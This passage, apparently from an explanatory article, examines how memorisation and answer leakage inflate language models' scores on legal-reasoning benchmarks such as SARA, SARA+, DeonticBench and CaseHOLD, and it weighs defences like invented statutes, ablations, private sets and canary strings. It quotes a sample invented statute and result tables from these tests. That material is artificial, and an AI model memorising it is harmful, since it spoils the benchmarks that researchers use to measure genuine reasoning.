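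Rewording a question is another common test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the law questions in MMLU, a general multiple-choice benchmark, fell by 19.8 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. The study attributes the fall to models' familiarity with particular phrasings, but indirect questions may also be harder to understand.

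### Statutes known by heart

US federal statutes have no copyright and appear on many websites, so a model has probably read them in training. To see how much this mattered, the GPT-3 study gave the model SARA's 100 yes-or-no test cases with and without the relevant statutes. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | With statutes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 71 | 38 |
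| No examples, told to think step by step | 65 | 49 |
| Four similar solved cases | 48 | 53 |
| Four similar solved cases, step by step | 60 | 48 |
| Ten solved cases with reasoning | 57 | 57 |

Only the two highest scores were significantly better than chance. The 71% also slightly overstates accuracy, because it is the best of ten results on the same test cases. Without the statutes, GPT-3 did no better than chance, so whatever it retained of the tax code from training was not enough to answer the questions.

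When GPT-3 was asked about section 152(d)(2)(A) without being given the text, its explanation incorrectly described the provision as covering a "brother or sister by whole or half blood". Siblings are in subparagraph (B), while (A) covers children and their descendants.

The researchers then tested GPT-3's knowledge of the US Code with ten sections from each of its 53 titles. Given the text of a section, GPT-3 named both the title and the section number correctly for 13% of the 530 sections. It did so for eight of SARA's nine sections, even though the text was SARA's edited version. When the researchers gave it a citation and asked for the text, it never recited a section exactly.

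Later models show a similar weakness with Chinese statutes. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that models' paragraph-level accuracy was about a third of their article-level accuracy. A model that recalls statutes this way may get a law's subject right and still get a condition or an exception wrong. Supplying the text doesn't completely solve the problem, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the text or a memorized rule.

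### Statutes made of nonsense words

To rule out memory, the GPT-3 study also used a program that writes statutes about things that don't exist. In condensed form, one of them reads:

```
§ 1001(a)   rolang          =  soultratessly or parkinse
§ 1001(b)   soultratessly   =  oxideney or chastiles
§ 1001(c)   parkinse        =  portle or frestes
```

The prompt states that Alexis is a portle and asks whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. The correct answer is no. A portle is a parkinse under (c), and a parkinse is a rolang under (a), so (b) does not apply. GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly but answered yes.

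This statute is two terms wide, because each definition lists two terms, and two levels deep, because it takes two steps to get from "portle" to "rolang". The table shows GPT-3's error rates by size, first without examples and then with two solved questions in the prompt:

| Width | Depth | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 3% |
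| 2 | 3 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 19% |

The correct answer to half the questions was "yes", so guessing would give a 50% error rate. About 97% of the errors were wrong "yes" answers. On the smallest statutes, GPT-3 therefore answered "yes" to roughly four in ten of the questions whose correct answer was "no".

Part of GPT-3's difficulty came from the wording of the question, which moved its accuracy between 52% and 77% on the smallest statutes. Giving it two examples removed every error at that size, perhaps because they showed what "applicable" meant. The examples helped much less when the statutes had three levels, so depth seems to have been a real obstacle. GPT-3 did equally well when the same definitions were written as ordinary sentences, so the numbered layout was not an obstacle.

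A made-up statute guarantees that the model was not trained on its rules, but made-up statutes are much simpler than real law. They have no exceptions, dates or amounts.

### Newer tests with invented law

Recent models can apply short invented statutes well. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68 cases right under the statute on spacecraft crews, which has exceptions.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks based on 500 bodies of new or little-known information written by experts. In one, a model has to learn the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and decide cases under it. When the researchers withheld the expert-written information, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, so memory was almost no help.

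With the material in the prompt, the ten models tested on *CL-bench* solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These figures include tasks on subjects other than law, such as game rules and financial instruments, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. Tasks have an average of 16.6 grading criteria each, so a model could apply the law correctly and still fail on something else.

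Real laws can become invalid or conflict with other laws, and models have trouble noticing. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that records when legal rules are valid and how they relate to each other. Models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the researchers had altered the supplied material.

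### Changing the amounts in SARA

A model may score lower on invented law because it relies on memory when answering questions about real law, or because the invented cases are harder. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing fictional and real material that differed in other ways too. A fairer test takes one case and changes a single thing in it.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues came close to this with SARA+, a set of altered SARA cases. They changed dollar amounts in the cases by up to 30%, changed numbers in the statutes, or did both. The table shows the results for SARA's 100 yes-or-no cases that involve numbers, in percent, next to each model's range of scores on the contamination quiz:

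| Model | Quiz | Original | New cases | New statutes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82.0 | 95 | 86 | 84 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

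Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the original scores. The two models with the lowest quiz scores held steady, which supports this conclusion. But among the other five, the size of the drop was only weakly related to quiz scores. With both changes, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each lost 24 points, although one scored above 90% on the quiz and the other around 50%.

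With only one change, all five models scored between 83% and 86%. Models that had memorised different amounts would be unlikely to fall to the same level. They may all have failed the same items, either because those items are harder or because their answer keys are wrong. GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-5.2 by 14 points with both changes, which is odd because GPT-5.2 computed about twice as many taxes correctly after the same changes (62% against 32%).

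When the models only translated the facts and a solver applied the altered statutes, the same five models scored 93% to 98% with both changes. These scores can't show whether the encoded statutes match the English text, because the answer keys come from the same code. If an altered amount in the code differed from the amount in the text, the solver would still match the key, but a model that read the text correctly would be marked wrong. Someone should check by hand the items that all five models missed.

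Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 81% to 73% with both changes, and GPT-5.1's fell from 82% to 66%. These scores don't distinguish memorisation from ordinary mistakes, but the tax computations could be used to do so. If a model had memorised the old answers, some of its wrong answers should match them to the dollar, and these matches could be counted.

### Answers inside the item

Items based on real decisions can reveal the outcome even to a model that has never seen the case. For example, in the analysis section of the immigration appeals used in DeonticBench, the appeals office (AAO) assesses the evidence and states whether the person meets each requirement. A model could predict the result from a phrase in this section such as "the petitioner has not shown". The researchers could not simply delete the section because it also contains the facts.

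Dou and colleagues therefore told GPT-5 mini to leave the office's analysis and decision out of its account of the facts. A human annotator then read each account and excluded any case whose text revealed the outcome, an intermediate finding or how the office had applied the law. A second review still found leaks and cut-off text, so the researchers regenerated the accounts and rewrote parts of them.

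The line between fact and analysis is partly a matter of judgment, and several annotators with a stricter guide would have drawn it more reliably. Editing may also fail to remove some hints about the outcome. The office deciding the appeal mentions the facts that mattered to its decision, so an account of the facts based on its analysis reflects that selection. If the account describes only what a petitioner failed to submit, a reader can guess that the appeal failed. The law section could contain similar hints, since the office chose which rules to quote.

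The year of a decision predicts the outcome even better in the hard subset than in the full set. Guessing "dismissed" for 2022 and "accepted" for 2023 and 2024 gets 21 of the 28 hard appeals right. This gives a macro-F1 of 74.7, higher than the 71.5 of the best general-purpose model in the April tests.

Worked steps can leak answers too. Suppose a bankruptcy item supplies the dollar limits for each exemption and asks for the full schedule. If the debtor owns only a hatchback worth $3,000, the supplied step already lists $3,000 as the amount the vehicle exemption can protect, and the model only has to copy it. If the debtor owns several things that compete for the same exemption, the model still has to work out how to divide the exemption among them.

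Solved examples in a prompt can also leak answers. A model shown the solution to one of SARA's paired cases could get its twin right by giving the opposite answer. The GPT-3 study used the most similar solved cases as examples, but took them only from the training set, which never contains a test case's twin.

### Hiding part of the item

Researchers can look for such leaks by removing something that the model should need. For DeonticBench's appeals, they could try several versions:

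- *Law without facts.* Nobody can decide an appeal from the law alone, so any score clearly above 50% on the balanced set would reveal a leak.
- *Facts without law.* A high score could mean that the facts hint at the outcome, or that the model already knows immigration law.
- *Facts without law, using a simple word-counting program.* Such a program knows no law, so if it learned to predict outcomes in cases held back from its training, the wording would have to be the reason. With 242 cases, it would need about 57% to rule out luck.

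Hiding the question can test for leaked solutions in SARA's yes-or-no cases, where each claim is different. A model that sees only the statute and the facts cannot know which claim to judge, so it should score 50%. This test would not work for the appeal cases, because the question is always whether to accept or dismiss the appeal. Worked steps need a separate test that keeps the steps but removes the facts and statutes.

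*CaseHOLD*, a benchmark about US court opinions, shows how to interpret results of this kind. A model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and picks that case's holding, the legal point it decided, from five options. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested current models on 406 items in four versions, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model | Original | Fictitious names and citations | Cited case's citation removed | Only that citation shown |
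|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |

Given only a citation and the answer options, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 74% right, compared with 20% for guessing, so it must remember a great deal of case law. But its score fell by only about five points when the citation was removed from the full question, so in most cases it could also work out the answer from the passage. A model's ability to answer from memory therefore doesn't show that its normal score depends on memory. To test that, researchers need to remove each source of information in turn.

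*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), an older test of the same benchmark, also replaced the citations with fictitious ones. The model's answers stayed the same in 88% of cases, though this changed about a tenth of the text.

### What each defence leaves open

Keeping the test private is the most direct defence against contamination. Al Zubaer and colleagues chose unpublished German exam answers partly for this reason. But to test a company's model, researchers normally have to send the items to the company's servers, so a private set is safe only as long as every company that receives it leaves it out of training. In an earlier study, researchers had already run the same public law answers through GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

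Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from checking it. Researchers could correct LaborBench's answer key because they had access to it. A model developer who suspects an error in a private benchmark's key has to trust the owner that it is correct. The owner could publish a random sample of the items and let an independent lawyer check the rest in confidence. The published items would no longer be secret, so the owner would have to replace them.

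OpenExempt avoids leaked solutions because its program can write new debtors for every test. However, developers can run the same program to produce training data. A high score would then reflect practice on this type of case, with the same assets and phrasings, and might not carry over to a real client. New cases also don't stop a model from relying on its memory of the real exemption statutes.

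Changing amounts and dates addresses both kinds of memory, but only if the change affects the answer. If Paul moves out on May 10 instead of May 20, Nora still counts as unmarried, and a memorised answer is still right. If he moves out on July 20, she no longer counts as unmarried, and the memorised answer is wrong. Moving a SARA case from 2017 to 2018 also changes the standard deduction, so the answer key must be recalculated.

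Decisions issued after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but later models may be trained on them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that developers frequently refresh their training data, which shortens the useful life of any public test. AAO decisions are also public, so a model with web search could look up the outcome of even the newest appeal. The facts of a recent decision can also reveal its outcome just as easily as those of an old one.

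A *canary string* is a unique piece of text, such as a long random number, placed in a document. If a model can reproduce it, the document was in the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes researchers using such strings to study what models memorise. Developers can also use a canary to find a benchmark file and remove it before training, if they choose to. But a model may learn the answers without being able to repeat the string, and developers can't use the string to find copies that omit it. When OpenAI's presenter copied line 2 of SARA's case 9, a canary elsewhere in the file would not have been copied with it.
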